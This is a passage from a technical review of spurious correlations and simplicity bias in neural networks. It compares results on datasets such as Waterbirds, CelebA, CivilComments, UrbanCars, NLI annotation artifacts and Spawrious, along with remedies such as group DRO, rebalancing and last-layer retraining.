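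Marty and colleagues tested the account on small networks trained to distinguish digits below five from the rest. In one experiment, the digit determined the label and its color agreed with the label 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on color, and those trained on more images relied on the digit. When they made the color less reliable, networks switched to the digit with fewer training images, as the formula predicts.

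In the watermark experiment, the researchers flipped the label for 15% of the images, so memorizing 50 watermark patterns from each of two sources gave better predictions than using the digit. As a result, the networks eventually stopped relying on the digit.

The predictions for OOD accuracy follow from these switches. If the unreliable cue is simple, more data should make a network more robust, because the core rule's better predictions come to outweigh its added complexity. If the unreliable cue is complex, more data should eventually make the network less robust. When both kinds are present, robustness should be greatest at intermediate dataset sizes. In the experiments, the theoretically best rule matched the real networks' accuracy on test sets with a broken correlation, for whichever feature was dominant. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of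 complex rules, since the weights already contain part of it. That would fit the ImageNet results on Waterbirds, though they did not test it.

The theory assumes that a learner uses one feature at a time and drops it entirely when it switches to another. Real networks switched gradually and used both features for a while. The theory was also tested only on small images and simple networks, because estimating L(p) requires training many networks from scratch.

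*Complexity Matters* arrives at a similar dependence on α by looking at training speed. In a two-layer network that has already learned the cue, the gradient on the core feature, which is the push that training gives it, shrinks to

4α(1 − α)

times what it would be without the correlation. The factor is 0.19 at 95%, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. In experiments with an unlimited supply of synthetic examples, the correlation made little difference to learning time up to a threshold, beyond which learning slowed sharply. The networks still learned the core feature perfectly at 99%, but a network with limited data might not get that far.

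### Learned but outweighed

These results weaken the claim that networks suppress core features, at least where the simple cue sometimes fails. They do not refute it, since the networks of Shah and colleagues still ignored the slabs when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time. Even a network that has learned the core feature may fail badly, because it can still give the cue too much weight.

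A simplified model in *Complexity Matters* shows why. Let the core feature contribute γ_c to the score for the correct label. The cue adds γₛ when it agrees with the label and subtracts γₛ when it conflicts. The average loss is then

−α log σ(γ_c + γₛ) − (1 − α) log σ(γ_c − γₛ)

where σ converts a score into a probability. Take γ_c = 2, so that the core feature alone would give the correct label a probability of 88%. With a 95% cue, the loss is lowest at γₛ ≈ 1.7. A conflicting example then scores about 0.3, which is barely correct. With a 99% cue, the lowest loss is at γₛ ≈ 2.9, and a conflicting example scores about −0.9, which is wrong. The core feature is equally strong in both cases, and both networks would be right if the cue were absent, just as the Waterbirds networks were right about birds on gray.

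This overweighting is the best choice for the training distribution, given how well the network has learned the core feature, so ordinary training creates no pressure to remove it. In the *Complexity Matters* experiments, highly correlated cues kept their weight long after the network had learned the core feature, while the weight on cues with a correlation of about 60% declined. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons that responded to the cue.

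Dominoes with a perfect cue therefore probably exaggerate how much of the core feature models fail to learn when the cue has exceptions. They don't necessarily exaggerate the loss of accuracy when the cue fails, since for the colored digits that loss was total whether the cue was 99.5% or 100% reliable.

The correlation alone does not determine the size of the loss. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) kept the correlation constant and changed the learning rate, the size of each training step. Networks trained with larger steps relied less on the cue, both on colored digits with 2.5% conflicting examples and on a ten-class MNIST-CIFAR with 10%. They link the effect to confident mistakes on the conflicting examples, which a perfectly correlated dataset does not contain.

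## What happens when data contain several overlapping cues

Dominoes and Waterbirds each have one spurious cue and one core feature. A natural photograph of a waterbird has many cues, such as the water, the light, the reeds and other birds nearby, and each predicts the label only some of the time. A cue's predictivity and availability help explain whether a network uses it. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, which for a single planted cue is the correlation strength. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

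### Predictivity against availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two properties separately. Each of their examples contained a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it at most as often. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values by a constant. Some use of the shortcut can be optimal in such data, so they counted only the excess:

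shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier

Reliance is 1 if the decisions follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. When the two were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. In the paper's illustrated example, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

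The group also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a · μ

where a is the amplification and μ is the distance from the class average to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, one that is right 85% of the time has 1.04, and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.25. A shortcut with 85% predictivity therefore wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature, while one with 60% needs about five times. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the preference, not its size.

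In images, a larger cue can be more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features, and a standard image network relied more on the color of the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird or blanking out parts of the background improved accuracy on images where the bird and background conflict. Networks may therefore rely on the background because it fills most of the picture, whether or not it is simpler than the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found no marked preference for backgrounds, but their networks were pretrained, and Hermann and colleagues report that pretraining helps.

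A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate outside such designed data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a cue rose with that correlation. When Waterbirds contained two shortcuts, the measure missed the one the network learned later.

### Redundancy in the data and in the network

Suppose that three cues are each right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are:

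0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If one of the three cues becomes random, the majority vote is still right 80% of the time. A model that used only that cue falls from 80% to 50% accuracy, even though the other two cues are still in the data.

| Condition | Majority vote | Model using only the affected cue |
|---|---|---|
| All three cues work | 89.6% | 80% |
| One cue becomes random | 80% | 50% |
| One cue reverses (right 20% of the time) | 70.4% | 20% |
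| All three become random | 50% | 50% |

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small pictures of geometric objects whose color, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which these cues conflicted. With three classes, a network that follows one cue completely scores 100% when graded by that cue and 33.3% when graded by any other. A fully connected network and a vision transformer scored close to 100% for color and 33.3% for the rest. A convolutional network also followed color, but less exclusively. When the group removed color as a cue, scale became the dominant cue.

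The order of preference roughly matched complexity, measured as the size of the smallest network able to memorize the labels. Memorizing the color labels took 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. On photographs of faces, networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but no cue dominated completely.

The cues so far all predicted the label perfectly, but *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, uses imperfect ones. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. A network trained in the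 ordinary way had an in-distribution (ID) accuracy of 97.6%. The accuracies below are calculated from that figure and the gaps the paper reports.

| Background | Object | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | about 99% |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 28.4% |

This does look like voting. The network usually follows the car when only the background or the object conflicts with it, but usually follows those two cues when both do. If the background stopped predicting the label and the object remained 95% reliable, the same network would score about 89%. If neither cue predicted the label, it would score about 74%.

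### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Many remedies need labels for the spurious cue, but natural data rarely have labels for every cue. Li and colleagues therefore gave several methods the labels for only one of the two cues in UrbanCars. With labels for the object, group DRO reduced the accuracy lost to a conflicting object from 11.0 points to 0.5, but the accuracy lost to a conflicting background doubled, from 15.4 points to 31.4. Training on a subset balanced by object raised the background loss to 60.2 points. With labels for the background instead, the background loss fell and the object loss rose. This is probably because the background is the easiest cue left once the object no longer helps, and vice versa, much as scale replaced color in the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues.

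Last-layer retraining caused a smaller shift, raising the background loss from 15.4 to 19.1 points. But even with labels for both cues, accuracy was 44.5% on images where both conflicted. On Waterbirds, which has a single cue, the method appeared much closer to a complete fix.

Li and colleagues also found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, a cue that nobody had planted. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have it. ResNet-50 recognized 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images. To test whether models rely on the watermark, the group made ImageNet-W by laying a similar one over every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested.

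This cue does far less harm on natural data than in the test. Carton is one class in a thousand, so even if the missing watermark explains the whole 28-point deficit on cartons, it lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.03 points. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the 26.7-point drop probably had causes other than reliance on the cue, such as the watermark covering part of the object.

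Trade-offs between cues were also weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training the last layer on watermarked images reduced the accuracy drop caused by watermarks from 25.4 points to 5.8 and hardly changed the network's measured reliance on backgrounds. Training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class from 30 points to 36, but each class has only 50 validation images, so the increase amounts to three images.

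### Spurious cues that take longer to learn

A network may learn several cues at different times. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. This is a problem for methods that identify spurious cues from what a network learns first, because their results depend on when they are applied.

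*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of how quickly a network learns a spurious cue, using a dataset called SpuCoSun. The task is to name the type of scene, so the background is the core feature, and the spurious cue is an object added by an image generator. In the fast version, recreational scenes usually contain a golf ball. In the slow version, they usually contain a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and the network learns this cue more slowly because it is more varied. In both versions, the usual type of object appears in 98.5% of the training images of each class.

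Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 21.9% with the fast cue and 29.3% with the slow cue. The slow cue did a little less harm, as one would expect if simplicity matters, but the harm was still large. Two of the three methods that infer the groups from a network's early behavior did clearly worse with the slow cue. JTT, for example, fell from 63.5% to 55.8%.

These results weaken the link between spuriousness and simplicity but do not eliminate it. Joshi, Xue and colleagues wanted the network to pick up the spurious correlation, so they made sure that it learned even the slow cue before the scene, which was the core feature. The experiment therefore compares two cues that are both easier than the core feature, and does not test a cue that is harder.

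### Words that predict part of the answer

Language data contain many weak cues. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and left clues to the correct label in their wording. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a simple classifier could label about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly without seeing the premise.

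Negation is one of the cues in SNLI. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of examples with a negation are contradictions, against 33.3% by chance. But only 3.3% of contradictions contain a negation, so the cue is absent from nearly all of the data. In the MultiNLI training set described in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), 1,521 of 206,175 examples combine entailment with a word such as "never" or "nobody". These exceptions to the cue are a small share of the data, but there are many more of them than in Waterbirds.

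Researchers disagree about whether such words are spurious at all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader also looks for negation and sarcasm. They model how the correlations arise by supposing that writers discard a share r of the negative sentences that contain a given word. The word then goes with a positive label with probability

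1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5 this is two thirds, and collecting more data in the same way does not bring it back to one half. Models learn these slight tendencies. When the group tested an SNLI-trained model on single words with no context, words strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than weakly associated words did.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition covers too much. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label, but changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. In his small model grammar, every word is uninformative only if exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, which real text would almost never satisfy. He concludes that deciding which correlations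 are dangerous requires knowledge of the subject. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) adds that balancing a dataset to remove too many correlations also discards meaningful information.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish words by whether they are necessary or sufficient for the label. A director's name in a film review is neither. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary for a contradiction, because removing it would change the label. A good model therefore has to use the word, even though adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always produce a contradiction. The distinction mattered when they erased cues from a model's internal features. Erasing a planted "!!" did little harm, but erasing the overlap in words between premise and hypothesis greatly reduced accuracy on the examples where overlap was misleading.

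Eisenstein's approach seems more useful for estimating harm. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they accept that the word "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants reviews classified correctly. Such a cue would cause many errors only if people began to use the word differently.

Joshi, Pan and He also compared the effect of word overlap in HANS, a constructed test, with its effect in natural examples from MultiNLI. When the premise and hypothesis shared words but the hypothesis did not follow, RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, was right on 56.2% of the HANS examples and 93.6% of comparable MultiNLI examples. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so the model's lower score on HANS reflects unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

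### Spanish or code?

Language models fine-tuned as classifiers also rely on one cue over another. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to separate Spanish passages containing computer code from English prose. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to tell the two apart. When the model was then given Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it classified them by language.

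The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, and gave each feature a strength score that works like a chess rating. Scores fitted without a given pair predicted its winner 92.4% of the time. But a feature's strength depended on more than the text. The scores for fine-tuned models correlated only weakly with those for probes on the same model's activations, and the winner of a few contests depended on how the features were combined. For example, the model relied on mood when it learned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but on confidence when the passages were confident and sad or hedged and happy.

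In this experiment, the two cues in each pair were perfectly correlated, which favors reliance on one of them, as it did with colors and shapes. The prompt also did not state the task. When prompts named the intended feature, the fine-tuned model usually relied on it more, so a benchmark that omits the instruction may exaggerate the problem for models that normally receive one.

### Which way single-cue datasets err

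A dataset with one planted cue probably overstates the harm done when a single natural cue fails. Natural cues are often imperfect, and results on UrbanCars suggest that a network trained on imperfect cues spreads its reliance over several of them. This evidence is indirect because the car and bird datasets differ in more than the number of cues. A network can also still ignore redundant information if one cue is nearly perfect and much more available than the rest.

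Synthetic benchmarks understate the harm of simplicity bias when several cues fail together. UrbanCars makes its two cues independent, so both conflict with the car in only one training image in 400. In natural data, one cause often changes many cues. Moving a wildlife camera from a lake to a desert changes the background, the light and the plants at once, so a network that relies on all three is no better protected than a network that relies on one. Single-cue datasets also make remedies look better than they are, because a method can succeed on Waterbirds without revealing which cue the network would rely on next.

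## Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

Researchers often test remedies for spurious cues on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. All three contain real photographs or text and have one annotated cue, but researchers created the correlation between the cue and the label only in Waterbirds.

### Where the correlations come from

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by labeling seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, so the background does not predict the label. To compute average accuracy, the researchers weight the test accuracy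 for each of the four combinations of bird type and background by its share of the training data.

Papers label the Waterbirds groups differently. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also identifies them that way, and lists the 3,498 images as landbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues' table therefore reverses both the bird and background names. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a known error in the dataset itself, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, so a network that correctly classifies these species as landbirds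 can lose measured accuracy on waterbirds.

The celebrity portraits in CelebA come with annotations for various traits. Researchers chose blond hair as the label and gender as the cue, but they did not set how often the two go together. CivilComments consists of comments from online forums. The task is to recognize toxic comments, and in the version used here the cue is whether a comment mentions any of eight identity groups: male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. The training sets have these groups:

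| Dataset and cue | Commoner label | Rarer label | Share with the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, land | 3,498 landbirds | 56 waterbirds | 1.6% |
| Waterbirds, water | 184 landbirds | 1,057 waterbirds | 85.2% |
| CelebA, women | 71,629 not blond | 22,880 blond | 24.2% |
| CelebA, men | 66,874 not blond | 1,387 blond | 2.0% |
| CivilComments, identity mentioned | 90,337 nontoxic | 17,784 toxic | 16.4% |
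| CivilComments, no identity mentioned | 148,186 nontoxic | 12,731 toxic | 7.9% |

The two natural cues are much weaker than the planted one. Guessing the bird from the background is right for 95% of the training images, while always guessing "landbird" is right for 77%. In CelebA, knowing the person's gender does not improve the best guess at all, because most women and most men are not blond. The same is true of identity mentions and toxicity. A finer measure is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the cue removes,

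1 − H(Y|A) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label in bits and H(Y|A) is the average entropy left within each value of the cue. The counts in the table give 69% for Waterbirds, 14% for CelebA and 2% for CivilComments.

CelebA and CivilComments have about the same mix of groups in their held-out data as in training, so their low scores come from grading each group separately rather than from a distribution shift. Blond men make up about 0.9% of CelebA, so a network that misclassifies half of them loses less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

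### Ordinary training, rebalancing and group DRO

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group,

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the sum covers the n_g training examples in group g. This change alone did nothing for CelebA. A large network can fit every training image, which leaves almost no loss in any group, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. Group DRO helped on CelebA only when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalizing large weights.

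Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simple rebalancing would do as well. They either sampled all groups equally often during training or discarded examples until every group was the size of the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses where the source reports it.

| Source and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, ERM | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) | – |
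| Same, groups sampled equally | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | – |
| Same, group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | – |
| Idrissi and colleagues, ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% |
| Same, groups sampled equally | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Same, groups cut to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% |
| Same, group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% |

In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, rebalancing did about as well as group DRO on all three datasets. They ask in their conclusion whether benchmarks on which such simple methods work well represent a real problem.

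The two results for ERM differ by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. Both teams selected models using validation data with group labels, but Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method. Their best ERM network for Waterbirds used batches of 4 images, while Sagawa and colleagues used 128. Much of the harm usually attributed to ordinary training on these benchmarks therefore depends on the training settings. However, finding good settings requires group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points, averaged over these three datasets and MultiNLI.

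Recent papers still report very different figures for ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% for ERM on Waterbirds. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a fixed model correctly classified 56.5% of waterbirds on land and 97.3% of landbirds on land. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports ERM results from 20% to 84% across its settings on Waterbirds and CelebA, while the robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%.

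The best recent methods do well on Waterbirds even without training images in which the background conflicts with the bird. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, to ignore backgrounds. Their worst-group accuracy was above 90% even when the background matched the bird in every training image. ERM scored 46.4% at that correlation in the superclass experiments. Group DRO depends heavily on the conflicting images, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% without them in the background-swapping experiments.

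CivilComments looks harder, especially when researchers separate the identity groups. The fixed model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* correctly classified only 44.0% of nontoxic comments that mention Black identity.

### What the networks' features contain

In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, refitting the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinarily trained networks from 44% to 89% on CelebA and from 61% to 79% on CivilComments. It did not improve the best group DRO networks, so their last layers were already close to the best possible for their features. Group DRO and reweighted networks often needed early stopping to score well, but it made little difference after refitting. Late in training, these networks may give the cue more weight without losing information about the core feature. *HSFM* (2026) starts from the same diagnosis and adapts only the classifier on top of frozen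 features.

The group then compared many architectures and kinds of pretraining, using 78 networks each for Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each for the satellite images of FMOW and a set of chest X-rays. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line

worst-group accuracy ≈ a + b × ID accuracy

once with the original last layers and once with refitted ones. The slope b is the number of points of worst-group accuracy that go with one extra point of ID accuracy, and r² measures how closely the networks follow the line, with 1 meaning exactly. The X-ray results use AUC instead of accuracy.

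| Dataset | Original last layer: b | r² | Refitted last layer: b | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| FMOW | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With the original last layers, the relation between ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was not entirely linear, despite the high r². Many Waterbirds networks scored about 20% on the worst group, largely regardless of their ID accuracy. On CelebA, the network with the best worst-group accuracy, 51%, had an ID accuracy of 95.45%, lower than the 96.2% another network reached. After refitting, the relation was almost exactly linear on both datasets. ID accuracy therefore seems a better guide to how well a network represents the core feature than to how much it relies on the cue. The X-rays are an exception, since refitting often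 didn't help there and the relation nearly disappeared.

Pretraining probably accounts for part of this relation, because it can improve both accuracies at once. It mattered far more on Waterbirds than on CelebA, as it did in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues. On FMOW, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a refitted ResNet-50 from 28% to 44%. Pretraining on unlabeled images also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 56% to between 85% and 89%.

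Training on Waterbirds added almost nothing for ConvNext Large, a bigger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. It reached 94% with its pretrained features alone and 94.3% after further training. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in that version of ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning. Training on CelebA, by contrast, improved the features of every network they tried. The best results with refitted last layers were 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

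### Reliance on the cue or too few examples

A network may do badly on a group because the cue misleads it, or because it has seen too few examples of that group. Worst-group accuracy does not distinguish between these causes.

Sagawa and colleagues' experiments show an effect of scarcity. In a group DRO network with a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images. For the largest group the difference was 1.0 point. The researchers then added a term to each group's loss,

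C / √n_g

where C is a constant they tuned. The term makes training concentrate on small groups, whose training loss is the least reliable guide to their test loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, whose smallest group is 25 times as large.

Scarcity is not the main problem on Waterbirds, however. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 56 = 224 training images, and Idrissi and colleagues' networks still reached 89.1% with these. The worst group had gained no new examples, but the background no longer predicted the bird. This fits the finding in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks trained on Waterbirds classify the same birds well against plain gray. Both results depend on pretraining.

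Bayes' rule shows how much reliance on the cue is best for the training distribution:

odds of the rarer label = odds given the cue × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the core evidence is under the rarer label than under the commoner one. The rule in this form assumes that, within each label, the core evidence is unrelated to the cue. "Blond" becomes the better answer for a man only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 66,874 / 1,387 ≈ 48. A classifier that ignored gender would need a ratio of only 5.7. For a waterbird on land, the thresholds are 62 with the background and 3.3 without it. For a toxic comment that mentions no identity, they are 11.6 and 7.8.

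Even an ideal classifier would therefore miss more blond men than blond women whenever the hair color was unclear, so low worst-group accuracy does not by itself imply simplicity bias. The calculation also shows that some of the difficulty comes from the rarity of the label. Idrissi and colleagues partly tested this by sampling the two classes equally often, without using the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.5% on CivilComments. The gains on Waterbirds (0.6 points) and CelebA (3.2 points) were within the error bars.

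Scarcity is unlikely to explain the low scores on CivilComments, whose smallest group has 12,731 comments. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding nontoxic comments, worst-group accuracy fell to 51.2%. Their suggestion that such discarding may remove most of a rare group does not fit here, because every toxic comment remains, as do roughly 11,600 nontoxic comments that mention an identity. The cause of the low scores is still unclear.

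### Are the cues easier to learn than the labels?

These datasets are evidence of simplicity bias only if their cues are easier to learn than their labels. *Complexity Matters* points out that researchers built datasets such as Waterbirds ad hoc, which makes it hard to justify claims about how complex the cues are.

The evidence from Waterbirds is mixed. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports that a network trained on colored digits at first relies almost exclusively on color, and finds similar results on Waterbirds. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, an ERM network correctly classified only 6.7% of its worst group after one pass through the Waterbirds training data. But a network that simply favored the more common label, "landbird", would also fail on waterbirds over land.

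For a more direct comparison, Izmailov and colleagues took each network's features before any training on the benchmark and fitted one linear classifier to predict the label and another to predict the cue. For Waterbirds, their plots cover worst-group accuracies upward from about 40% for the bird and about 80% for the background, so the background was much easier to predict from the weakest features. Pretraining seems to remove most of this difference. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained networks did about equally badly whether they had to predict the bird or the background. Poor results on Waterbirds are therefore probably due to simplicity bias in networks with weak features, but in the pretrained networks that researchers usually test, they are mostly due to the strong correlation between bird and background.

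On CelebA, the plots cover about the same range for hair color and gender, roughly 70% to 90%, so they don't suggest that gender is the easier of the two. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compared ordinary networks with networks held close to a linear approximation. On both CelebA and Waterbirds, the ordinary networks learned the majority examples sooner and were more prone to spurious correlations. But learning the majority examples first doesn't show that the cue is simpler, since it could be because there are more of them. Izmailov and colleagues even found that gender became harder to read from many networks' features during training on CelebA.

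The cue in CivilComments is probably simple, since a few words often reveal that a comment mentions a religion or a gender. But insults are often easy to spot too, and none of these experiments compares the difficulty of the two tasks. Even if the cue is easier, it removes only 2% of the uncertainty about the label, so a network would gain little by relying on it alone. CivilComments is therefore weak evidence about simplicity bias, though it is useful for measuring unequal error rates.

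### Generated images with chosen correlations

*Spawrious* avoids some of these problems by using generated images. It contains 152,064 photorealistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and an automatic captioning system filtered out bad ones. Every breed is equally common, so a rare label cannot explain the errors.

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one training set and 87% in another. In the remaining images, all breeds share one background. In the test set, each breed appears against a background it never had in training, usually one that went with another breed. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds during training, and the other two breeds share another two. The test set swaps these pairs of backgrounds.

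Each version comes in three levels of difficulty. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had the following average test accuracies:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

All the methods tested scored 98% to 99% on in-distribution data, so the drop in accuracy on the new backgrounds is large. In newer background-swapping experiments, group DRO's average accuracy on the six tasks ranged from 71.5% to 95.1%, which also leaves room for improvement.

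The makers tried random pairings of breeds and backgrounds and set the difficulty levels by how well an ordinary classifier did, with no theory of why some pairings are harder. The levels therefore do not measure how complex the cue is, and the ResNet-50 even did worse on the medium many-to-many task than on the hard one. Choosing pairings because a network fails on them also makes the hard tasks a poor guide to the harm from a typical background. In addition, no test image has one of its breed's usual backgrounds, which is probably more extreme than most natural shifts.

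## Measuring how much difficulty a spurious cue adds to a benchmark

Worst-group accuracy does not separate the effect of a spurious cue from other causes of difficulty. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, proposed a score for how much of the difficulty comes from the cue. They wanted to explain why the best remedy on one benchmark can be among the worst on another.

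### Benchmarks that disagree

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets. Bell and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracies from that study and found that the ranking of methods often changed between benchmarks. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, at 91.0%, but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, at 23.7%. Ordinary training scored 69.1% on Waterbirds and 37.6% on NICO++. Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even the scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with natural shifts.

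On NICO++, the disagreement probably has little to do with spurious cues. Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, built the dataset to test how well models cope with new contexts, rather than around one cue. They used search engines to find about 232,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object, in contexts such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues used 60 of the kinds and six of the contexts, making 360 groups. Their version of last-layer retraining uses the validation images, of which NICO++ has only about 25 per group. The method's average accuracy was also low, at 75.6% against 84.5% for ordinary training, so it may have had too few images to fit 60 classes.

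### The score K

Bell and colleagues train the same network twice. One copy gets ordinary training (ERM). For the other, they weight each training example by

w = N / N_g

where N is the number of training examples and N_g the number in the example's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795 / 56 ≈ 86, and a landbird on land gets about 1.4. Every group then counts equally, so a network gains nothing by relying on the background. The score compares the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels of the worst test group:

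K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, ERM network) ]

Statisticians call such a ratio a Bayes factor and use it to compare how well two models explain the same data. A high K means the network does much better on the worst group once the cue is no longer useful. If K is near zero, the two networks do equally well or equally badly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst group consists of three waterbirds on land. The ERM network gives the correct label probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, and the reweighted network gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Then

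K = ln [ (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2) ] = ln 27 ≈ 3.3

or 1.1 per image. Now suppose that the birds are tiny and blurred, and that both networks give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Both get every image wrong, so worst-group accuracy is lower than before, but K is zero because the background is not what makes the images hard.

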